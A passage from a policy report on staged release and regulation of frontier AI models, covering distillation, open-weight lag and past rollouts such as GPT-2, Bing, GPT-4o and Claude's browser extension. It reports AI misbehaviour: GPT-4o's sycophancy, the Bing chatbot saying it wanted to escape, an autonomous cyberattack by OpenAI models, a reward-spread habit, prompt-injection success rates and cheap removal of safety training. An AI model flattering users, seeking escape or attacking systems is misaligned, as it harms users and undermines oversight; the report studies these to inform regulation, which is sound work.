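Vetting customers seems to work better. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, though some attempts may have gone unnoticed. Blocking some of a model's abilities also helps, because competitors cannot train on answers they never receive. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model, whose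 safeguards Zhipu judged to be weaker. But Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on barely touch on those subjects, and the original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

The three American agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This would make the stolen data less useful, but it is the kind of hidden restriction that caused the dispute over Fable 5. It could also affect honest evaluators, who may look like distillers when they send thousands of similar prompts. A regulator that allowed the practice should at least require developers to exempt registered evaluators.

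### Resale and fine-tuning

Resale can hide who is using a model. Anthropic describes proxy services that sell access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it, spreading their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic also says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own model's work. Anthropic had no chance to vet those customers.

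If something similar happened to Heron, the limits on users and countries would fail even though every account appeared to be in order. Each host sees only its own share of the traffic, so a network that looks harmless to each one may be obvious in their combined records. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see. A deployment card could require this, although pooling records would also expose more of honest customers' activity.

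Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training, and another in which even harmless training data weakened a model's safeguards. Checking the customer's data is therefore not enough. The developer should repeat its safety tests on each customised version before deploying it, and keep its classifiers running afterwards. If something still goes wrong, the developer can delete the altered model from its own servers, which it could not do if the customer had downloaded the weights.

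### Harm outside the API

An API limits what users can take from the developer, but an agent with internet access can damage other people's computers while its weights stay on the server. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models carried out an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The regulator therefore has to limit tools, network access and unsupervised working time separately, as Heron's stages do.

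### How long the restriction matters

Keeping one model behind an API achieves less once people can download another that is just as capable. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index and collects its findings over time in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimate the lag in cybersecurity alone.

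| Estimate | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

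The lag rises and falls with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

Popular benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

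The cybersecurity estimates are the most relevant to an ability that a regulator wants to withhold. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its newer results suggest that the lag has shortened. Barry's later figure comes from different tests and neither confirms nor refutes this. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

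Heron would spend about five and a half months in its internal and partner stages. If rivals learn mainly from publicly sold models, partly by distilling them, those stages would delay the arrival of an open-weight model that matches Heron. If rivals rely mainly on their own research, the stages would use up most of Heron's lead before it went on sale. The block on cyberattack skills in the public version would then soon stop limiting anyone able to run the matching open-weight model.

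On either assumption the lead lasts months, while open-source maintainers have a backlog of reported flaws that could take years to clear. Repairs also have to reach users quickly, because attackers can use a published fix to build an exploit before users receive it. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

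### The case for open weights

An organisation that downloads a model can run it without sending private data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI lists these advantages and adds that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. Open models also put downward pressure on prices, and low prices benefit attackers as well as legitimate users. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither open model got as far as Opus 4.6.

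Mozilla gives examples of people whom commercial services neglect: a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal. These are good reasons not to regulate small models, but a scheme limited to frontier models would not apply to them.

Independence is a stronger argument at the frontier. When the US government forced Fable 5's withdrawal in June, customers outside the US lost access through a decision they had no say in. A downloaded model would have kept working. Open models can also be useful in an emergency. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions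 more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that attackers adapt much faster than defenders such as hospitals.

Shevlane responds to the objection that structured access concentrates power in a few companies. Publishing the weights, Shevlane argues, lets everyone use a model but gives them no say in how others use it, and governments, rather than developers, could set the rules of access. This reply addresses the concern about who makes the rules better than the concern about dependence, since customers would still need someone else's permission. Shevlane also suggests a central platform that hosts many developers' models under common standards, and ways for outside researchers to study a model's internal workings remotely. Both would recover some of the benefits of openness, though the platform would have to obey the government of the country it was in.

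### Approving a release of weights

American policy has so far mostly left open-weight models alone. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models does not appear to cover them. A ban on American releases alone would not have changed the current lag, because the best open-weight model is Chinese.

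For the releases it can control, a regulator would have to decide what earlier stages had proved. Heron's months behind an API would show how it behaved with classifiers, logging and known users, all of which disappear when the weights are public. Other people could also alter the model cheaply. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Users can get past some safeguards without altering the model at all. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got it to comply by trying again a few times.

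Toh and Jain therefore regard resistance to adversarial fine-tuning as the decisive test for an open-weight release. To run it, a regulator would give skilled testers the weights, suitable training data and a budget far above $200, then measure what the altered model could do.

If testers fail to break a published model's safeguards, that is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a hosted model. A hosted model's safeguards only have to hold until the company notices an attack and repairs them, while a published model's have to hold for as long as the model is worth misusing. It would be safer for the regulator to assume that someone will remove every safeguard, and to approve publication only if it would accept the model without them. The regulator should judge the model against the open-weight models already available. A developer publishing something similar to those would then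 need to provide little evidence, while the first to publish a new dangerous ability would have to show that the model is acceptable without safeguards.

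## What developers' phased rollouts revealed

Developers have released models in stages since 2019, mostly without a regulator's involvement, and some have published what they learned. Their accounts provide a rough check on d, the chance that a limited stage reveals a hidden danger in time. In two of the best-known cases, somebody noticed the problem early, but the developer widened access anyway.

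### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the later stages, in which OpenAI released versions with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion, the full model, in November. The stages limited how capable a model the public had, but not who used it or for what, because anyone could download and keep each version.

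During the nine months, OpenAI staff looked for misuse by monitoring websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding, and it had declined by May. They found no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this did not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

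Outside partners studied the larger models before their release. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers considered hand-picked fake news stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was around 75%, similar to real New York Times articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found that going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than the previous increase in size. This was useful evidence for deciding whether to release the full model, because it suggested that doing so would add little to the existing danger.

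Solaiman and colleagues list the partners' research and the minimal evidence of misuse among the reasons for releasing the larger versions. But OpenAI was also losing control of the timetable, because students at two universities had independently replicated GPT-2 and one group had published its version. Stability AI lost control much faster in 2022. It offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

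### GPT-3: a waitlist and unexpected misuse

In June 2020 OpenAI began admitting developers and researchers to a private beta of GPT-3, and it kept a waitlist until shortly before March 2022. It reviewed their planned uses and limited how much they could use the model and how long its answers could be.

OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of outputs to prevent long misleading articles, but a pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules.

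OpenAI responded to these discoveries by writing new policies and building classifiers for the content it was seeing, and it ended the waitlist once it was more confident of catching misuse. The post does not date each discovery, but the waitlist was in place for most of the period it describes. Misuse could appear at this stage because customers built apps for the public, so many of the people using GPT-3 had never dealt with OpenAI. OpenAI would probably have missed this misuse if it had admitted only the staff of vetted companies.

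The beta also revealed a problem that OpenAI handled less well. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial companions. In 2020, some users said they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about suicide and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

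OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. These steps addressed only one customer and one kind of app. In early 2025, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI was still not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

### Bing: a warning from India

Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and was available through a waitlist to selected people in over 169 countries. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), testers had been attacking the underlying model since the previous summer and had put the chatbot through many rounds of red-teaming. The company limited the number of participants to discover misuse before a broader release, but at first it did not cap the length of conversations.

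Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon ran into problems in long conversations. It called itself Sydney, told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, and said it wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft's report on the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, said that 71% of ratings for the AI's answers were positive but that chats of 15 or more questions could provoke replies in a tone the company had not intended. In a follow-up under the same title, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per chat and 50 exchanges a day. Only about 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages. The company relaxed the limits as it made improvements, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reports that by June users could have 30 exchanges per chat and 300 a day.

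By this account, the preview worked well. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, the notice that first loosened the caps, explained that internal testing would not typically produce such long chats. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

*‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, quoting hostile replies from a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney. Fortune, which published the article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled those that Roose and others later received. Microsoft acknowledged that it had tested earlier versions in India. A Bloomberg report in The Star (2023) adds that the company spent months trying to tune out such aggressive responses.

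A New Yorker investigation from April 2026, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, found that Microsoft had released an early version in India without completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalled that the breach was "completely ignored". Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in the Indian test and later confirmed it.

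Microsoft responded to the early evidence, but inadequately. It capped long chats within two weeks of the public preview, which suggests it could have done so beforehand. Gupta's complaint may not have reached anyone who could make that decision. The Microsoft representative who answered it did not seem to know what the chatbot was.

### GPT-4o: a test that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according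 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had A/B tested the update before launch, giving it to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old version. The users in the test seemed to like the update. It also generally scored well on standard evaluations, though none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. However, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

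Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to the flattery and set up an internal channel to discuss it. Users in the A/B test were more likely to return every day, a measure that had become important to the company. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI's A/B test had a comparison group, which most limited releases lack, but the results still misled the company because it had measured whether people liked the model, not whether it was good for them. A longer test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. Cancer regulators face a similar problem when a drug shrinks tumours but doesn't help patients live longer.

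A small test would have been unlikely to reveal the most serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test of 10,000 people would have included about seven such users, and nobody was checking for those signs. The estimate does not show how many would have been ill without ChatGPT.

Restoring the earlier version did not solve the problem either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn version was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases.

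OpenAI changed its process. It promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good, and in some cases to let volunteers test models early. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was better in outside tests at recognising mental health problems. Yet in October the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

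### Claude in the browser: three stages

Anthropic's more recent rollout of its browser extension came closer to a planned sequence of stages. The extension lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms using the customer's logins. Its main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page or an email to make the model act against its user. The pilot started in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

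Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a first stage limited to 1,000 subscribers, with risky categories of website, such as financial services, blocked. In the company's tests, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic said it wanted to bring the success rate much closer to zero before widening access. Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and thought even the pilot was unwise.

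In November Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan. It also ran a different test, which gave an automated attacker 100 attempts at each task. The original safeguards let through 7.6% of attacks on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's newest model at the time, and the improved safeguards let through 1.4%. In 2026 Anthropic extended access to all paying customers and let Claude act without asking for approval each time. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with the latest safeguards, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

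By then Anthropic had retired the test it developed for the original pilot, because its newer models had resisted every attack in it. On a harder test written with professional attackers, Opus 4.5 with the November safeguards failed 16.7% of the time. That figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier 1.4%, because the attacks and some settings differed. Even so, customers who joined in November were probably more exposed to skilled attackers than the published result suggested. A regulator could guard against this by retesting the current product whenever a stronger test becomes available, without waiting for the developer to request another expansion.

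It is hard to tell how much the pilot contributed. Anthropic says its library of attacks comes from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use, but it does not say in any of the three announcements how many of the attacks came from real use or whether any customer suffered one. The company may have achieved most of the improvement through testing rather than the pilot.

### GPT-5.1: a small fault that spread

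A limited stage can also miss a fault that seems too trivial to report. In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often, but the company was not especially alarmed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the habit became much more noticeable in GPT-5.4, which led the company to investigate again.

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins increased because of a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality that customers could select. The reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the habit spread to answers without the personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested that model in Codex, the company's programming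 tool, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

The goblin habit is too minor to need a regulator, but a more harmful habit could spread in the same way, and a company that treats each model's release as a separate case may miss it. GPT-5.5's testers had an advantage because they had seen the fault in earlier models. In a staged scheme, the tests in each model's internal stage should therefore cover faults recorded during the previous model's public stage.

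### When the developers learned of each problem

The main discoveries fall into three groups:

| When the evidence appeared | Discovery | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| In a limited stage | GPT-2: the largest model was only slightly more convincing than the next largest | Released the largest model |
| In a limited stage | GPT-3: medical spam and racist roleplay | Changed its policies and monitoring, then ended the waitlist |
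| Only after wide release | ChatGPT: the scale of psychological distress among users | Added monitoring and trained a safer model |
| Only after wide release | GPT-5.1: a growing habit of mentioning goblins | Did little until the habit grew |
| Earlier, without adequate action | GPT-3: emotional dependence on chatbots | Banned some uses, but did not monitor ChatGPT for distress |
| Earlier, without adequate action | Bing: hostile replies in India | Tuned the model, but capped long chats only after the preview began |
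| Earlier, without adequate action | GPT-4o: excessive flattery | Released the update, then withdrew it |

Some discoveries could go in more than one group. The Bing preview showed Microsoft that long chats triggered the hostility, which the company already knew about. Distress like that of ChatGPT users had been seen before, but not on that scale. The browser extension is not included because Anthropic has not said what it learned from the pilot's users. More recent models would add examples to the first two groups. Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared in monitored internal use, while the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal emerged after general release.

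Bing and GPT-4o are the most instructive cases. OpenAI launched GPT-4o even though testers had noticed its flattery and the people deciding on the launch knew about it. Having a regulator decide would not have helped if OpenAI had sent it only the test scores and user ratings, which looked good. The regulator would also have needed to hear from the testers who noticed the flattery.

Problems also varied widely in how long they took to appear. Bing's hostility and GPT-4o's flattery became obvious within days of the systems reaching a large and varied audience. Emotional dependence develops over weeks or months of use, so a short rollout stage would reveal little about it, however many people took part.

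### What these cases can establish

These cases show that a limited stage can reveal problems that tests missed and that a developer can ignore them, but not how often either happens, because companies choose what to publish. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o failure after users had mocked the update in public. If another company quietly fixed a similar fault during a pilot, there may be no record of it. Microsoft's first-week report on Bing did not mention the earlier complaint from India, so anyone who relied on that report would have put the hostile replies in the first group instead of the third.

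Early users may also be selective about what they report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that outside auditors might fear losing access if they shared unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, which would also bring in a wider range of uses.

OpenAI and one of its former employees disagree about GPT-2 because no one knows what would have happened without the stages. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now describes the release as an example of "outsized caution" relative to the system's power. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, who helped write the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting its history. Brundage considers the release a sound example of proceeding gradually.

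The closest thing to a comparison is the students' replica of GPT-2. OpenAI saw no significant misuse after the students published it, which suggests that the model was less dangerous than the company had feared and that the delay prevented little harm. But OpenAI could not see what skilled groups were doing. Even if the delay was unnecessary, it may have been reasonable, because OpenAI knew less in February than it did in November.

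The older models also lacked the abilities that most worry regulators today. GPT-2 could not find a security flaw or help anyone make a weapon, so its uneventful release is almost no evidence of how well a limited-access stage would work for a model with either ability.

Hindsight makes early warnings look more reliable than they may have been. Suppose testers object to 20 of every 100 updates, and two of those 20 turn out badly. Heeding every objection would delay 18 harmless updates to stop two bad ones. If the testers objected to only three updates, including the two bad ones, ignoring them would be much harder to defend. The published account of GPT-4o is consistent with either possibility. A developer could find out which is closer by recording every objection before a launch, including those it overrules, and checking a year later which were right.

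## Who decides on expansion, and on what evidence

Microsoft widened access to Bing's chatbot, and OpenAI to GPT-4o, after someone had noticed a fault in each system. Each company decided for itself which evidence mattered and whether it was serious enough to delay expansion. Under a staged authorization, a rule written before each stage begins would settle both questions.

### What an expansion rule contains

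An expansion rule names the measures that count, the thresholds they must meet, a minimum period or amount of use, a decider, a deadline, and what happens if nobody decides. For Heron's move from 50 partners to the public, it might look like this:

| Part | Rule for Heron |
|---|---|
| Measures | Misuse, safeguard failures, incidents and repeats of the main tests |
| Thresholds | No serious incident with an unknown cause; no unrepaired jailbreak above level 2; testers chosen by the regulator fail for ten days to direct a complete cyberattack |
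| Minimum use | Three months and 60 million requests, 5 million of them with the model working unsupervised |
| Decider | The regulator |
| Deadline | 30 days after the company files its results |
| Default | Heron stays with its partners |

The rule needs both a minimum period and a minimum amount of use. With only a period, the company could leave Heron almost idle for three months and then apply. With only an amount, partners running automated jobs could reach 60 million requests in six weeks, too soon for slow harms such as emotional dependence to appear.

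The default outcome when a regulator misses a deadline determines who bears the burden of a delay. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA's medical officer Frances Kelsey rejected thalidomide. Under the 1938 drug law, she could have let it through by missing the deadline. The opposite default also has a drawback, because a regulator can then block a model indefinitely without giving a reason.

A better default would depend on who is late. If the company misses its deadline for filing results, the authorization should lapse, since the company may otherwise stay at a profitable stage and report nothing. If the regulator is late, the partners should keep their access, and the company should be able to ask a court to order a decision, but not the expansion itself.

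In an emergency, the default should be to stop the model. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI has a central control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the control system itself fails.

### Fixed criteria and case-by-case judgment

The main reason to fix criteria in advance is to prevent anyone from adjusting them to fit the results. Once a product is ready and customers are asking for it, a company or an official can nearly always find a reason to discount one bad result. Fixed criteria also help competitors see that the regulator treats them alike, and help courts review its decisions.

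But a list of criteria covers only the failures people anticipated when writing it. GPT-4o's flattering update would have passed any gate built from OpenAI's approval tests, because none of them measured flattery. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a similar case with a model trained to work on long tasks. Limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests. No written threshold would have triggered the pause, because nobody had a measure for those failures yet.

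OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, combines the two approaches. OpenAI decides in advance what level of test performance would suggest that a model has reached a new risk tier, then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. It treats the abilities drawn out in a one-time attempt as a lower bound on what users might achieve. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

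In those cases judgment made the company more cautious than the test results alone required. The company could also use the same discretion to excuse a bad result, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which it had done. A regulator could limit this by making the fixed criteria necessary for expansion but not sufficient. Officials could then use their judgment to hold a model back, with written reasons, but could not waive a failed criterion. If a test became obsolete, they would have to replace it before seeing the new results. This arrangement gives officials considerable power to refuse expansion, so it only works if the company can appeal.

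### Written gates in a hospital system

Duke University's health system has tried setting written conditions for expansion on a small scale. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and cites its source for each claim. Over 11 months, 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks. In a randomised trial, Scout cut task time by 37.6% with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The health system first opened Scout to a few hundred people, then in July 2026 to 8,306 accounts whose holders had to complete a short course.

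The written gates do not govern that rollout, whose stages the team defined only in hindsight. They govern the prompts that clinicians save for reuse:

| Scale | Evidence required | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| One user | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks every answer | The user |
| About 1 to 5 users | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least five patient cases | Local team |
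| About 6 to 20 users | At least 30 evaluated runs, now including safety; teaching material | Local team, with central review |
| Everyone eligible | Continuing automated checks and audits, with major findings reported | Health system's governance body |

These gates contain most of what an expansion rule needs. The default is sound because a prompt that nobody reviews stays at its present scale. The numerical thresholds are weaker. If each case simply passes or fails, a success rate above 85% in five cases means five out of five. A prompt that is right 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time, while one that is right 70% of the time would still do so 17% of the time. Even 30 runs without a failure would, by the rule of three, be compatible with a failure rate of one in ten. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

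The reviewers' knowledge mattered at least as much as the numbers. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a prompt for discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only someone familiar with clinical documentation could spot the error. The team told the model to copy medication details word for word, first in that prompt and later for every user.

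By August, clinicians had saved and used 752 such prompts, of which two had completed approval for the whole health system. The framework was new and many prompts probably suit only their author, so the low number doesn't show that the gates are strict. A more serious limitation is that saved prompts accounted for just 19% of tasks. Clinicians typed or pasted prompts for the rest, and the only check was their own reading of the answers. Tighter control might not have helped, because restrictions on writing prompts had led people to keep them in personal documents that nobody could review.

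A regulator of general-purpose models would face the problem of that other 81% on a far larger scale. A saved prompt is for one task, and a reviewer can compare the answer with the patient's record. Even Scout, which only searches records, received 46,485 different prompts in 11 months. Heron's customers would make millions of different requests, many with no correct answer to check against. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk date from before general-purpose systems, and that safety standards begin by specifying a product's intended use. An 85% score with one set of tools may also be a poor guide to how a model performs with another.

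The gates at Duke also measure whether honest users get good answers. For Heron, the regulator is mainly concerned with dishonest users and rare disasters, which 30 or even 30,000 ordinary tasks would seldom reveal. A regulator could still write similar gates for specific tasks at the partner stage, such as repairing code in hospital software.

### Monitoring results as evidence

Four kinds of result from a stage could count towards an expansion decision, and a developer that wants a favourable answer could distort all of them:

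| Result | How a developer could game it | How a regulator could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse found | Search less, or define misuse narrowly | Plant test accounts and measure how many the company catches |
| Safeguard failures | Hire weak testers, give them little time, or block only the exact prompt reported | Choose the testers and have them try variations |
| Incidents | Call them bugs, or keep an investigation open until after the decision | Inspect the full log and treat open cases as unresolved |
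| New test results | Train on similar questions, or repeat a test until the model passes | Keep some questions secret and require a report of every run |

A threshold based on the number of problems found would penalize the developers that look hardest. Suppose two developers each report 12 cases of serious misuse. The regulator had planted 40 fake misusers among each developer's customers, and the first developer caught 30 of them while the second caught 10. At those detection rates, the first probably had about 16 real cases and the second about 48. Real misusers hide better than planted ones, so both estimates are probably too low, but comparing them is more informative than comparing the equal totals. The regulator should also treat faults that a developer found and fixed more leniently than faults that outsiders had to report.

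Incident counts depend on who classifies the events. Under its framework, OpenAI decides whether an event qualifies as a safety incident, how severe it is and whether the law requires a report. These steps are reasonable, but a regulator that sees only the final reports cannot tell how many events the company screened out. Duke's logs offer a partial remedy. Scout records every use of a saved prompt along with the response, its citations and any feedback, so the team can find users who may have been affected by a defect.

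Repeating a test can turn a failure into a pass without any improvement in the model. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing by luck, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Companies have good reasons to repeat tests during development, so the regulator should not ban repetition. It can instead ask for a list of planned tests before the stage starts and all the results afterwards.

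### The developer under its own framework

The choice of who decides on expansion should meet four tests. To avoid capture, the decider should not profit from a particular answer or depend on someone who does. It should have the expertise to understand the evidence. It should decide before the model is out of date. Anyone the decision goes against should be able to appeal to someone else.

Developers easily pass the tests of expertise and speed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before staff may use a model outside the isolated research environment, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and how easily its behaviour can be monitored. Some of these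 tests replay records of earlier programming work. Before public release, the company also runs automated attacks on its most advanced models and has outside testers examine the most capable. It re-examines alerts from internal use as well, so evidence from one stage informs the decision about the next.

OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on expansion. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections. A board committee provides oversight, according to the company's *Preparedness Framework*. Everyone involved works for or governs the organisation that gains from a release, so the process fails the test of capture. It also fails the test of appeal, because a member of the public who thinks a release is premature has nowhere to take the complaint.

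Developers sometimes decide against their own commercial interest. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which obliged the company to add stronger safeguards. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had paused some training of its newest model for a fortnight. These decisions are some evidence of restraint, but they followed an attack by OpenAI's own models on another company, when the pressure to be careful was unusually strong.

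AI companies' written safety frameworks contain few commitments that outsiders can hold them to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse, and some frameworks have changed since.

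Several companies also judged their risk relative to competitors, which could let all their standards fall together. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's suggested remedy. Developers would agree on thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one, so a careful company would fall less far behind its rivals. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or what would count as adequate.

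### The developer with duties to report

The EU's code of practice and state laws in California and New York add outside scrutiny, but the developer still decides whether to move a model from a few users to many, and none of the three requires official permission. Companies that sign the EU code must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and New York's law takes a similar approach.

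The EU does have some power afterwards, since the AI Act allows the Commission to restrict or recall a model. But the timing of the reports limits their use in expansion decisions. Under the EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Heron's four months with partners could begin and end between two scheduled reviews. A regulator that wanted to use the reports would need one at the end of each stage.

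California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because they are less likely to break a vague promise than a precise one. A law could avoid this by specifying what an expansion rule must contain and letting the developer propose the numbers.

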